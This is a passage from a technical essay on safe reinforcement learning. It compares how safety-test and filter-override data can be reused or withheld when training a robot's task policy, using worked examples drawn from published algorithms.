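No method took an unsafe action. The strict two-phase version did worse than SafeExpOpt-MDP, which doesn't separate the phases, and the two-phase approach came out ahead only with early stopping. Most of the loss seems to have come from running the safety phase to completion, since stopping it early recovered more than half of the shortfall. The results are single figures from one map, with no measure of spread, so the exact gaps shouldn't carry much weight. The experiments also used a fixed β instead of the one the proof requires, so the formal guarantee doesn't strictly cover them.

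A second experiment, on randomly generated 20 × 20 grids, shows an advantage of separating the phases. SafeExpOpt-MDP sometimes settled on a poor policy because it hadn't expanded the safe region far enough, while SNO-MDP reached the best achievable reward once it moved to its second phase. The agents could measure the safety of neighbouring states without entering them, so learning which states were safe was easier for them than it would be for the robot on the dock.

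In the fourth step of its first phase, SNO-MDP updates the reward model along with the safety model, and the second phase starts from that reward model. ES² depends on this reuse of the early data. If the agent discarded the reward measurements, its reward intervals would stay as wide as they were at the start. The upper bound on reward outside the certified region would then always exceed the lower bound inside it, and ES² could not stop the exploration until no doubtful states remained within reach. Withholding the early data from the reward model would therefore remove most of the benefit of the early stopping that made the two-phase approach competitive.

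### The price of exploring without a reward

In theory, the amount of data the first phase needs depends heavily on whether the reward guides the agent's exploration. In reward-free reinforcement learning, the agent first explores with no reward signal. It then receives a reward function and must compute a near-optimal policy for it without collecting more data.

Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, analyse learning both with and without a reward, which allows a rough comparison. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode, and ε the shortfall in return that the designer will tolerate. When the agent has the reward from the beginning, its total shortfall over T steps is at most of order √(H³SAT). Setting the average shortfall per episode to ε gives a requirement of about

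H⁴SA / ε²

episodes. The bound for their reward-free algorithm is about

(S²AH²/ε + H⁴SA/ε²) · (log(1/δ) + S),

where δ is the permitted probability that the result fails. For small ε the H⁴SA/ε² part dominates, so the reward-free bound is larger by a factor of roughly log(1/δ) + S. With 100 states and δ = 0.05, that is about 103.

Both expressions are upper bounds that omit constants and logarithms, so the exact ratio may differ in practice. But the extra factor of S is unavoidable in the worst case, where any such method needs at least on the order of S²A/ε² episodes. Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the framework.

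The reason is that an agent with one known reward needs only a single number for each state and action, the average value of the states the action leads to. An agent that must be ready for any reward needs the probability of each of the S possible next states. A delivery robot that already knows its reward would need all these probabilities only if its designer made it ignore the reward during the safety phase.

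### What a safety constraint adds to that price

*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) presents SWEET, a framework for exploring safely without a reward. SWEET needs about as many episodes as the best methods without a safety constraint, up to constant factors. With high probability, no policy it runs during exploration violates the constraint.

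SWEET starts from a baseline policy that the designer knows to be safe. It builds a model of where each action leads and, for any policy, computes an upper limit U on the model's prediction error. It then looks for the policy with the largest U among those that are certainly safe, runs that policy with a few random actions mixed in, and updates the model. Exploration ends when the largest U is small enough.

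The rule for what counts as certainly safe changes as the model improves. Suppose the ceiling on expected cost is 0.1 and the baseline's cost is 0.05. The random actions can add at most 0.01, and the designer reserves another 0.01 as a buffer. The agent may use only the baseline, plus its random actions, until the baseline's predicted cost plus U falls below 0.08. It can then choose any policy whose predicted cost plus U is at most 0.09, so the true cost stays within 0.1 even with the random actions added.

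The result depends on several assumptions:

- The designer has a baseline policy whose expected cost is below the ceiling by a known margin.
- For every constraint the agent may face, some policy satisfies it with room to spare.
- The designer supplies the cost function, so the agent has to learn only where its actions lead.
- U satisfies a technical condition (it must be concave and continuous in the policy), which Huang and colleagues meet by defining a new kind of value function.

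The baseline policy is the most important of these, because without one the agent's first random action could break the constraint. Huang and colleagues argue that many engineering systems already have a safe but mediocre controller, and that designers could otherwise build one by imitating experts. For the robot on the dock, the baseline might be the long route with no slope.

Even with a supplied cost function, a constraint can be partly unknown because the robot may not know the dynamics. For example, the designer knows that going over the edge is unacceptable, but the robot has yet to learn which slopes would send it there. SWEET can handle this case, but not one in which the robot doesn't know which outcomes count as harmful.

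SWEET limits only the expected cost of an episode, which still allows an occasional fall. Xiong and colleagues use a stricter measure, the sum of the violations at every step. Their method has no baseline policy and has to learn the costs. It begins by treating every action as safe and rules actions out as it learns where they lead, so it can't avoid violations altogether. The bound on total violation during exploration grows with √(ST), so four times as many steps allow twice as much violation. This would be reasonable for minor bumps but not for falls from a dock.

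SWEET's task policy comes entirely from the exploration data, because the agent receives a reward only after it has finished collecting data. Without the exploration data, it would have nothing to plan from. SWEET is therefore close to the opposite of withholding, even though the reward does not influence exploration.

### Exploring only where the task needs it

An agent that learns its constraint before it has a task policy doesn't yet know which parts of the constraint will matter. Massiani and colleagues repeated their hovercraft test with a policy that chose actions uniformly at random. This policy could choose any unsafe action, so the model had to learn nearly the whole boundary. After 197 samples, the model missed 9% of the safe set, compared with 43% for the original policy.

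A designer who trains the constraint model first has to prepare for a policy closer to the random one. Knowing the task early can narrow down what to prepare for. Neither version of the experiment involved learning from reward, so no task learner could have reused the data.

In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025), Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues use the task to decide what the agent should explore. Their algorithm, SageDynX, is for systems such as drones and racing cars that can't return to a starting position after each experiment. The designer knows the safety constraints, such as where the obstacles are, but not exactly how the vehicle will respond to its controls. Prajapat and colleagues rejected exploring everything first and maximising reward afterwards as "extremely inefficient".

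SageDynX keeps a set of plausible dynamics models and solves two planning problems. The optimistic problem finds the best return that any plausible model would allow. The pessimistic problem considers only policies that are safe under every plausible model and computes a lower bound on their return. The algorithm stops once the two returns are close enough that further exploration could add very little.

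Suppose the optimistic return for a delivery is 10, the pessimistic return is 7, and the designer will accept a gap of 0.5. The gap is 3, so the robot keeps exploring. If more measurements lower the optimistic return to 8.2 and raise the pessimistic return to 7.8, the gap shrinks to 0.4 and the robot can stop, even if it has learned nothing about the far side of the dock. ES² similarly compares a cautious estimate of what the agent has with a generous estimate of what it might gain.

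While the gap is still too large, the agent follows a policy that is safe under every plausible model and, under at least one of them, reaches a place where the model is uncertain. The designer can favour uncertain places near the optimistic route. If the agent arrives, it takes the measurement it wanted. Its model could be wrong and lead it somewhere else, but the deviation then shows where the model was inaccurate. After each useful measurement, the agent replans immediately. It always keeps a safe path back to its starting region but doesn't have to take it.

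Exploration guided by the task has the same worst-case time bound as complete exploration, because the agent may still have to learn the dynamics everywhere before the gap closes. The agent also can't discover a safe policy if it can only get there from its current policy by passing through unsafe ones. For example, the robot might never find a good route beyond a slippery strip.

SageDynX puts all its measurements into one dynamics model, which it uses both to certify safety and to plan for reward. There are no separate safety data to withhold, and the stopping test requires the model's estimates of the return.

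### Gathering information under an uncertain model

Massiani and colleagues argued that the agent needs no special exploration, but As, Sukhija and colleagues conclude in *ActSafe* (2024) that it does. The results differ mainly because Massiani and colleagues allow occasional failures, which the agent can learn from. An agent that avoids every action it can't certify as safe will never run into the boundary by accident, and may stay inside its initial safe region indefinitely even if a much better policy lies just outside.

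ActSafe therefore begins with a phase devoted to learning the dynamics. The reward and cost functions are already known. The agent learns a dynamics model that estimates its own uncertainty, and it treats a policy as safe only if the expected cost stays within the limit under the worst plausible dynamics. Among the safe policies, it runs the one it expects to visit the states where the model is most uncertain. As the uncertainty falls, the worst-case cost falls too, and more policies qualify as safe. After a set number of episodes, the agent switches to maximising reward and continues to update the same model.

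Safety and eventual near-optimality are guaranteed, but the number of episodes sufficient for the guarantee grows at least with the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by 64 or more. Like most bounds of this kind, it mainly shows that the exploration phase can end, and is too loose for a designer to use in choosing how long that phase should last.

On simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, the agent explored for ten episodes without using the task reward, then used the model it had learned to plan how to swing the pole upright. It incurred no safety cost during exploration, whereas an unsafe exploration method and a version that ignored the model's uncertainty both did. Its final reward was lower than theirs, which As and colleagues attribute to its caution.

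The agent achieved all of that performance using data it had gathered only to reduce uncertainty. This is quite strong evidence that such data can help with a task, at least when it informs the task policy through a dynamics model. The result doesn't show that a policy-gradient learner could use the data safely, because this agent never treated the recorded actions as good choices for the task.

A larger version of ActSafe works from camera images in Safety-Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. On three tasks where the agent received a reward only for success, ActSafe clearly outperformed a greedy version that collected data by pursuing the task reward. The greedy version rarely found any reward, so it had little to guide it. ActSafe broke the safety limit once. In a sparse-reward cart-pole task, it also beat an agent that explored with random actions and was free to behave unsafely at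 first. This suggests that choosing what to explore matters more than being free to try anything.

These larger experiments are less safe than they look, because the agent first collected 200,000 steps of warm-up data with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. This was less than 5% of the total, and As and colleagues suggest that it could represent training under supervision. But learning is riskiest when the model is least accurate, so a real robot would still need protection during the warm-up.

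A dedicated exploration phase also earns little reward while it lasts. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces this phase with a constraint on information. In each episode, the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose trajectories pass through enough uncertainty to be informative. The constraint changes the agent's behaviour only when the best policy for the task would not be informative enough.

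The agent checks safety by drawing a number of possible dynamics models and requiring the policy to respect the limit in all of them. With enough draws, at least one is probably close to the truth. If each draw has a chance p of being close enough, the number M needed for confidence 1 − δ is

M ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − p).

For 95% confidence, about 430 models are needed if the chance per draw is 0.7%, and about 60,000 if it is 0.005%. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number of models their theory requires can be large, but report that far fewer were enough in practice. They tested the method in simulation and on a physical robot. Like the other methods, it requires prior knowledge. The designer needs an initial model with a known limit on its error, and at least one policy that would be safe under every model within that limit.

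This method separates safety learning from task learning the least. The agent trains its dynamics model on every earlier episode, and the same trajectory can earn reward and provide information about safety. A designer could not label individual steps as tests and remove them, because the information requirement shapes the whole policy for the episode. A designer who wants the option of leaving tests out of policy updates needs a method that records which actions were tests.

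### Learning about danger from hypothetical behaviour

All of these methods require the agent to take measurements in the environment. ReQueST, which Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, moves the safety phase out of the environment. It uses a dynamics model trained on existing data to generate hypothetical trajectories. A person labels the states in these trajectories as good, neutral or unsafe, and a neural network learns to predict the labels. The agent acts only after this training, so it can learn that a state is unsafe without entering it.

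The method generates trajectories that are likely to be informative, such as those on which several versions of the reward model disagree, or those that the model expects to be very good or very bad. Checking the ones it expects to be very good can reveal where the model has mistakenly given a high reward to something the person dislikes. Reddy and colleagues tested the method, ReQueST, on a two-dimensional navigation task and a car-racing game, with simulated users providing the labels. ReQueST learned to detect unsafe states before the agent acted, and its reward models transferred to new starting conditions better than those of earlier methods.

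ReQueST can teach the agent only what the person already knows. Someone watching an imagined trajectory can tell the robot that going over the edge is unacceptable, but probably can't say at what slope its wheels will slip. That information has to come from the dynamics model, and a model trained only on dry, level floors is unlikely to predict a slide correctly. If the existing data contain no slipping, somebody still has to test the robot on a slope.

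ReQueST also reuses its safety data for the task. It uses the labels to train a single model that predicts both reward and danger, and the agent plans with that model. But because the agent never carried out the hypothetical actions, they aren't in its experience for a policy gradient to reinforce by mistake.

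## The case for using every action, with correction

A measurement of the floor is equally accurate whether the robot took it as a safety test or during a delivery. When the robot creeps down the slope, it records its starting position, its action, the reward and how far the wheels slipped, all of which could help it deliver faster. Physical robots also collect data slowly, so dropping the step wastes the time spent collecting it. On this view, the wrong sign in the two-action example came from the update rule, which was built on the assumption that the task policy had chosen every action. A rule without that assumption can produce the correct sign from the same data.

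### Weighting the steps

The most direct correction is to multiply each step's update by an importance weight,

w = π(a|s) / b(a|s),

where b is the behaviour policy. In the two-action example, the forced tests changed the actions' shares of the data from 50% each to 35% and 65%. The weights are 0.5/0.35 ≈ 1.43 and 0.5/0.65 ≈ 0.77, and the gradient becomes

0.35 × 1.43 × 0.5 × 1 − 0.65 × 0.77 × 0.5 × 0.8 = +0.05.

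This is the correct value, and the learner has used every step to compute it.

The denominator of each weight has to be the overall probability of the action, including during tests. Suppose the designer instead divides by the probability under whichever rule chose that step. The testing rule always picks the second action, so each forced step gets a weight of 0.5/1 = 0.5, and the gradient is −0.025. The sign is still wrong because the testing rule never tries the first action, and no weight can make up for that. The designer therefore needs to know how often the rule intervenes in each state, which is easy for a rule that intervenes at random and much harder for a person with a stop button.

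Longer tasks are more difficult. A weight for a single step corrects the choice of action, but not the fact that earlier tests led the agent to different states. To correct for that too, the learner has to multiply together the weights of all the steps so far. Each weight averages 1 under the behaviour policy, and so does the product, but the product's spread grows quickly. If the steps are independent and w² averages ρ, the variance of the product over H steps is

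ρ^H − 1.

In the example, ρ is about 1.10. The variance is 1.6 after 10 steps, 111 after 50 and about 12,500 after 100. By then a typical trajectory has a weight of about 0.01, while fewer than one in 500 has a weight above 100, so the estimate depends on a few rare trajectories. Designers often use capped single-step weights instead, which keep the variance manageable but reintroduce some of the bias.

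### Learning values from other policies' actions

Q-learning doesn't need weights, because the maximum in its target doesn't depend on what the agent did next. Orseau and Armstrong's results on interruptions rely on this property.

Many robots have continuous actions, which make the maximum hard to compute. Soft actor-critic (SAC), the task learner in most of the designs below, trains a policy network alongside its Q function, or critic. The critic learns from the recorded actions, but its target uses a fresh a′ drawn from the current task policy. To update the policy, SAC draws another fresh action at a recorded state and shifts the policy towards actions with higher Q values. The recorded action never enters the policy update, so a forced test can't become more likely just because it appears often. It affects the policy only through the critic's estimates and through which states are in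 the replay buffer.

The critic needs an accurate record of what the agent did. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' safety critic, for instance, trains on the action the agent executed after any redrawing, and its buffer can include data from other policies. The learner also has to use the critic's estimate after every step. If it adds up several recorded rewards first, some of the actions behind those rewards may have been tests, and the original problem returns.

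### Fitting a model of the environment

A learner that fits a dynamics model can use any transition, whatever the reason for the action. Only the task policy's factors in a trajectory's probability mattered in the *SafeExplorer* proof, whereas fitting the model depends only on the environment's factors, so the testing rule's probabilities drop out of the calculation.

This fails if the choice of action depended on information that the record doesn't contain. Suppose the dock is damp half the time, and the robot's wheels slip in 60% of tests on damp floor and 10% on dry floor. The overall rate is 35%. If a supervisor who can see the floor orders 90% of the tests when it is damp, the record shows

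0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10% = 55%.

If the supervisor instead allows 90% of the tests when the floor is dry, the recorded rate is 15%, which is a more dangerous mistake. Collecting more data in the same way won't help. Withholding the tests from the task policy won't help either, because the constraint model still trains on them and learns the same wrong rate. The remedy is to record what the supervisor saw.

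The motive can also matter if the model is too simple. Suppose the robot assumes that slipping increases in proportion to the slope, when it actually rises sharply near the limit. If most of its data come from tests near the limit, the model will overestimate slipping on gentle slopes, and the robot will avoid good routes.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, present a current example of the model-based approach, an algorithm called SOOPER. The agent starts with a safe but mediocre "prior" policy, which the designer has trained in a simulator or on old data. Before each step, the agent checks whether

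C + γᵗ · Q_c(s, a) < d,

where C is the cost so far in the episode, d is the budget, and Q_c is a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the prior. The estimate includes a penalty for places where the dynamics model is uncertain. With a budget of 5, a cost so far of 3 and no discounting, the agent may take an action with an estimated further cost of 1.5. If the estimate is 2.5, the prior takes over.

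Every executed step trains the dynamics model, whichever policy chose it. The task policy learns only from trajectories that the model generates. Each trajectory ends where the prior would take over, and the task policy receives a conservative estimate of the reward the prior would collect from there. This encourages the task policy to find safe routes that earn more reward than the prior does. The prior's actions can improve the predictions used to train the task policy, but no update treats them as the task policy's own choices.

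SOOPER adds a bonus for visiting uncertain states to the task reward and has no separate phase for safety learning. Wendl and colleagues criticise methods that expand the safe region first, including *ActSafe*, for using computation and exploration on a policy unrelated to the task. SOOPER's reward guarantee applies from the first episode. Its total shortfall over N episodes is at most of order Γ^(7/2) · √N, where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics. If Γ grows slowly enough, the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero.

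In five runs on a physical race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, SOOPER earned roughly twice the prior's reward and stayed within the safety limit throughout training. It also stayed within the limit on all five simulated tasks where the prior had trained under the wrong dynamics. The safety guarantee assumes that the prior is safe and that the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate. In practice, Wendl and colleagues use the disagreement among several neural networks as a substitute for accurate estimates. They compared SOOPER with other complete algorithms, so the results don't show how much the prior's steps contributed.

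### Recovery RL: one step, two records

Without a dynamics model, the designer has to choose whether to put the proposed or the executed action in the learning tuple. *Recovery RL* stores each step both ways. A safety critic estimates the discounted probability of a future violation, and if the estimate is too high for the action the task policy proposes, a recovery policy acts instead. The recovery policy and the safety critic train on the executed action and the cost. The task policy trains on its proposed action, with the reward and next state that the executed action produced.

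In *Recovery RL*, the relabelled tuple accurately describes what happens when the task policy proposes that action, because the recovery policy stays in place. A similar relabelling misled Q-learning in the route example, where the learning tuple recorded "continue" although the robot had run a test, because the aim there was to learn what continuing would be worth once the tests had stopped.

In an ablation on a simulated task, where a robot arm had to lift one block without toppling the others, the agent rarely succeeded without relabelling, probably because the critic never received data on the blocked proposals. It learned the value of the recovery actions but had to extrapolate the value of the action the task policy kept proposing. Training a critic on executed actions is therefore not enough if a filter keeps the task policy's choices out of the data.

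*Recovery RL* also has something close to deliberate safety tests, because the designers collected examples of violations before training. In the navigation tasks, they started the agent in various places and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In the block task, they guided the gripper towards the target and added noise to its movements to make toppling likely. These data train the safety critic and the recovery policy but not the task policy, which learns from every later step. Without this early training the system did much worse, but 1,000 transitions worked about as well as the usual 20,000.

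The main measure was the number of successes divided by the number of violations, with 1 added to each. *Recovery RL* did 2 to 20 times better on this ratio than the next best method across six simulated tasks, and about 3 times better on a physical surgical robot, though with only three runs. The competing methods that used a safety critic trained it on the same early data, so they didn't score lower for lack of that data. But they combined reward and safety in a single policy, and none added the deliberate violations to the task policy's updates. The comparison supports having a separate recovery policy but doesn't show whether withholding the violations helped.

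### A safe guide for a student

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, let the task policy learn directly from another policy's experience. A "guide" learns to explore safely in a controlled environment, and a "student" learns the real task. Instead of the task reward, the guide is trained with a bonus for the distance it moves at each step, subject to a limit on expected cost. Its training also favours varied actions. Safety violations are acceptable while the guide is learning but not once the student starts.

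In the more successful version, each episode starts with the student in control. At the first sign of a safety cost the guide takes over and keeps control until the episode ends. The student's and the guide's steps go into separate buffers, so the designer can control the mix in each update. Each step also has a capped importance weight,

I(s, a) = min(max(π(a|s) / b(a|s), I_low), I_high),

where π is the student and b is whichever policy chose the action. The student's own steps, when recorded, have a weight of 1. With limits of 0.1 and 2, a guide step with a raw weight of 10 would count only twice. The weights apply to the reward critic, the safety critic and the student's policy. Dividing by the guide's own probability is safer here than in the two-action example, because the guide varies its actions instead of always forcing the same one.

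The student also receives a bonus for choosing actions that the guide would be likely to choose. The bonus depends on how unsafe the student is, so it fades as the student becomes safer. In this respect the design is the opposite of withholding, because it deliberately teaches the student to imitate the guide for a while.

Yang and colleagues ran each of their simulated navigation tasks ten times, with up to eight hazards. Only their switching method kept behaviour within the safety limit throughout training. They also tested two variants on the simplest task. When the guide collected all the data, training was safe, but the student didn't learn a safe optimal policy. When the student collected all the data, it learned a safe policy of similar quality but broke the limit early in training. The guide therefore mainly kept training safe, and its data could not replace the student's own.

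The content of the guide's data seemed to matter. A guide trained without the distance bonus explored a smaller area, and its student took longer to reach a good policy. The slower learning could be due to the data or to the imitation bonus, since the guide affects both. The ablations didn't test the importance weights, so their contribution is unknown.

### Sharing data between two learners

Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, train a task agent and a safety agent on the same simulated experience. Each has its own reward and its own buffer. The safety agent earns up to 1 per step for staying away from the unsafe region and incurs a large penalty for entering it. Because discounting would shrink a distant penalty, the penalty is

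−1 / (γᵗ(1 − γ)),

which grows with the time t at which the agent enters. With exact learning, this makes the value positive for every state from which the agent can stay safe and negative for every other state. After training, the filter accepts an action if its safety value is above a threshold, and otherwise substitutes the safest action it can find.

When the agents enter the unsafe region, the safety agent stops recording, but the task agent continues until the episode ends. This is the reverse of withholding, because the safety agent receives less data than the task agent. The safety values assume that an episode ends when a violation occurs, so later steps would not fit that assumption. A separate loss trains the safety agent to treat states inside the region as bad. Sue and colleagues say this minimises interference with the task agent, but they did not compare it with letting both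 agents record everything.

The method was tested on a simulated car that had to steer around a forbidden circle on its way to a goal. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Method | Return | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Task policy with no safety measures | 46.38 | 1.7% |
| Cost penalty that fades during training | 13.37 | 85.5% |
| Task policy with the learned filter | 7.08 | 100% |
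| Automatically adjusted cost penalty | 2.84 | 100% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | −2.10 | 100% |

The filter had the highest return of the methods that were always safe, although the task policy lost about 85% of its return with the filter on. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because the shortest path went through the forbidden circle. But the task policy had also learned without the filter, so it had no experience of working around it. Sue and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the agents independent can hurt performance when their aims conflict, and may cause deadlocks.

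Independence also has an advantage, because the same filter kept three other policies completely safe, including one that acted at random, and a fourth safe in 98.8% of episodes. A safety agent can evidently learn a useful constraint from actions that another agent chose for reward. It is less clear whether the task agent would gain from actions chosen for safety, because it doesn't receive any in this design.

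### Exploring close to the task policy

Another way to limit the mismatch is to choose exploratory actions that differ only slightly from the task policy's. COX-Q, an algorithm from Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, does this and stores all its experience for reuse. Off-policy learners generally need less data because of this reuse, but Li and colleagues point out that most safe reinforcement learning is still on-policy. Off-policy methods tend to underestimate costs and often explore without regard to the safety limit.

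COX-Q explores by shifting the average action of a Gaussian task policy while keeping its spread the same. It limits the shift by capping the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, at δ. When the shift reaches this limit, w² averages e^(2δ). With δ = 0.01, the variance of a 100-step importance weight would be about 6, compared with 12,500 in the two-action example. COX-Q relies on critics instead of these weights, but the calculation gives an idea of how close the new data stay to the task policy.

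The algorithm chooses the shift in two stages:

1. It picks a direction. If the expected cost is within the limit, it moves towards actions that might earn more reward. If not, it looks for a direction that improves both reward and cost.
2. It picks a distance. It shortens the shift if the full distance would push the expected cost over the limit. It also adjusts the maximum distance according to the costs in recent data.

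Its critics predict a range of possible rewards and costs, and on most tasks it discards the highest predicted rewards and the lowest predicted costs. This counteracts the tendency to underestimate costs.

Li and colleagues tested it in a driving simulator, with 512,000 training steps and 2,000 test drives per scenario. The three numbers in each cell are for overtaking, an intersection and a T-junction.

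| Method | Collisions in testing | Unsafe events in training |
|---|---|---|
| CPPOPID (on-policy) | 331 / 183 / 195 | 3,697 / 4,969 / 5,513 |
| CAL (off-policy, cautious cost estimates) | 186 / 23 / 36 | 1,544 / 739 / 1,675 |
| TQC-ORAC (off-policy, less restricted exploration) | 97 / 18 / 28 | 3,215 / 3,589 / 3,837 |
| COX-Q | 99 / 12 / 21 | 1,665 / 1,123 / 1,794 |

COX-Q had at most about half as many unsafe training events as TQC-ORAC. It also avoided TQC-ORAC's excessive caution when overtaking, where TQC-ORAC ran out of time in 887 test drives. CAL had fewer unsafe training events than COX-Q in all three scenarios, so exploring still made training less safe. Each method had only one training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

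These results show that a task policy can learn well from exploratory actions if they stay close to its own. They are weaker evidence about a robot testing its grip, because COX-Q explores mainly to find better rewards, not to locate the limit. Its control of training costs also depends on accurate cost estimates. In the navigation tasks, where costs were rare, the critics underestimated them early on and the agent exceeded the cost limit.

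### When the data are far from the task policy

The main objection to using every action is that deep off-policy learning can become unstable when another policy collected most of the data. Yang and colleagues say they use importance weights because of this risk, known as the "deadly triad". The triad consists of a function approximator such as a neural network, targets that depend on the learner's own estimates, and data from a different policy.

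Deliberate tests could easily cause this problem. Suppose the robot's tests always consist of driving onto the slope and then backing off. Its critic uses one shared number, w, to estimate two values: w for driving onto the slope and 2w for continuing down it. Every reward is 0, so the correct value of w is 0, but it starts at 1. Backing off has its own estimate, which is correctly 0. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, each recorded drive onto the slope changes w to

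w + 0.1 × (0.9 × 2w − w) = 1.08w.

After 100 updates, w is about 2,200. The target uses the value of continuing because that looks like the best action on the slope, but the robot never continues, so it never gets the data that would correct the estimate. Each update to the first value also raises the second.

A modest amount of the task policy's own data would prevent this. An update from a drive that continued down the slope and ended with a reward of 0 would change w by 0.1 × 2 × (0 − 2w) = −0.4w. If more than one in six of these updates came from such drives, w would shrink towards 0 on average. This fits what Yang and colleagues found when the guide collected all the data, although they didn't establish that instability was the cause. The objection is therefore serious for a learner that relies mostly on tests, but much weaker for one that runs them occasionally and also lets the task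 policy act in the places where the tests happen.

If the task policy can't safely act there, a designer can train the safety critic to overestimate the risk of actions that the data don't contain. Bharadhwaj and colleagues add a term to the critic's training that raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the buffer. Errors about unfamiliar actions then tend to make the agent too cautious instead of too bold. Their method had up to 50% fewer catastrophic failures than earlier methods. However, a robot with such a critic may avoid the slope even where its wheels would grip, until a deliberate test provides the missing data.

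## The case for treating the safety mechanism as part of the environment

Suppose the robot on the dock has a safety filter that caps its speed near the edge, and the filter will stay on after training. Whenever the task policy proposes driving fast there, the robot drives slowly. The cap is then a fixed feature of the dock, like the friction of the floor, and the task policy can learn about both from what happens when it proposes an action. Withholding the overridden steps from policy updates would remove the only data on what happens when the policy proposes a blocked action.

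This argument is about overrides, and it applies fully to deliberate safety-learning actions only if they continue after training, as a weekly brake test would. Most tests stop once the constraint model is good enough. If the task policy's value estimates still include those tests, they will be too low for the short route.

### Overrides and tests in one model

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) provides a model that covers both cases. It adds an action selection function, P_A(a|π, s), to the Markov decision process. This function gives the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. For a safety filter, it moves the probability of each blocked action to its replacement. For a testing rule that takes over at random, it mixes two policies, as in Orseau and Armstrong's interruption scheme.

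A designer can treat either mechanism as part of the environment if the executed action depends only on the current state, the proposed action and chance. The model also allows the executed action to depend on the whole policy. For example, a supervisor might intervene more often as the policy becomes riskier, and the environment would then change whenever the policy did.

Applying this to the two-action example shows how little it does for tests. The rewards were 1 and 0.8, and the testing rule forced the second action on 30% of steps. Suppose the task policy still proposes an action on those steps, and the learner records the proposal. Proposing the first action earns 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94 on average, and proposing the second earns 0.8, so the gradient is

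0.5 × 0.5 × 0.94 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = +0.035.

The sign is now correct, whereas recording the forced actions gave −0.085. But dropping the forced steps gives the same result, since +0.05 on the 70% of steps that remain is +0.035 per step overall. The robot runs the test whatever the task policy proposes, so the proposal doesn't affect the reward, and the forced steps add only noise. This also holds in longer tasks, provided the proposal doesn't influence whether or how the robot runs a test.

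Treating such tests as part of the environment therefore gives a policy gradient the same average update as leaving them out. Overrides are different because the policy's proposed action triggers them.

### Four ways to record an override

Let a be the action the task policy proposes and ã the action the agent executes. The reward r and the next state s′ are always the ones that followed ã. Let p be a penalty that applies only when the filter intervenes. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define four learning tuples:

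| What the learner receives | Learning tuple | Better suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | (s, a, r, s′) | On-policy learning |
| Proposed action with a penalty | (s, a, r − p, s′) | On-policy learning |
| Executed safe action | (s, ã, r, s′) | Off-policy learning |
| Both of the last two, after an override | (s, a, r − p, s′) and (s, ã, r, s′) | Off-policy learning |

The proposed action suits on-policy learning because it came from the current policy. The executed action describes the transition accurately and suits off-policy methods, which can learn from actions the current policy may never have chosen. Krasowski and colleagues make both recommendations directly. The other two rows follow from these recommendations, because the penalty doesn't change which action the learner receives and the last option includes the executed action.

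A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the robot is equally likely to propose driving fast or slowly, the filter changes fast to slow, and every step costs 1 point. A policy-gradient learner with no baseline that records executed actions will see only slow driving, followed by a reward of −1. The gradient on the logit for slow driving is 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5, so the learner makes fast proposals more likely. Dropping the overridden steps pushes it the same way, because the remaining steps are all slow too. If the learner records the proposals instead, the gradient is

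0.5 × 0.5 × (−1) − 0.5 × 0.5 × (−1) = 0,

which is correct because both proposals have the same result. With a penalty of 0.5 for each override, it becomes

0.5 × 0.5 × (−1) − 0.5 × 0.5 × (−1.5) = +0.125,

and the robot learns to propose driving slowly.

An off-policy learner that records executed actions will correctly value slow driving at −1, but it gets no data about proposals to drive fast. Relabelling filled this gap in *Recovery RL*. The fourth option also fills it, because each overridden step provides a value of −1 for driving slowly and −1.5 for proposing to drive fast.

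The off-policy recommendation therefore depends on what the Q function is meant to estimate. This can be the value of executing an action or the value of proposing it, and the designer has to choose the tuple that matches.

The type of filter also affects which actions the agent executes. Krasowski and colleagues note that projection, which replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one, makes the agent execute actions on the boundary of the safe set disproportionately often. Projection may therefore supply some of the boundary data that the constraint model would otherwise need from deliberate tests, though only at the boundary the filter already enforces. A fixed fallback concentrates the extra data on one action, while a random choice among the safe actions spreads it evenly.

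### What a safety-wrapped environment preserves

*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) proves that, with a correct filter, a learner trained on its proposals in the filtered environment won't settle on a policy that is good there but poor in the original one. The proof starts with an environment E and a checker that identifies the safe actions in each state. The safety-wrapped environment, E′, leaves safe actions unchanged and replaces each unsafe proposal with an action chosen uniformly at random from the safe ones. The transition probabilities and rewards for an unsafe proposal in E′ are therefore averages over the safe actions.

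Any safe policy in E produces the same transitions in E′, with the same probabilities and expected rewards, because it never triggers a replacement (Lemma 1). Wrapping the environment therefore doesn't remove or devalue any safe policy.

Lemma 2 covers the other direction. Every policy in E′, including one that proposes unsafe actions, behaves exactly like some safe policy in E. That safe policy divides the probability of the unsafe actions equally among the safe ones. If the robot proposes driving fast 50% of the time, driving slowly 30% and stopping 20%, and only driving fast is unsafe, the equivalent safe policy drives slowly 55% of the time and stops 45%. A safe policy can therefore earn any reward that is available in the wrapped environment.

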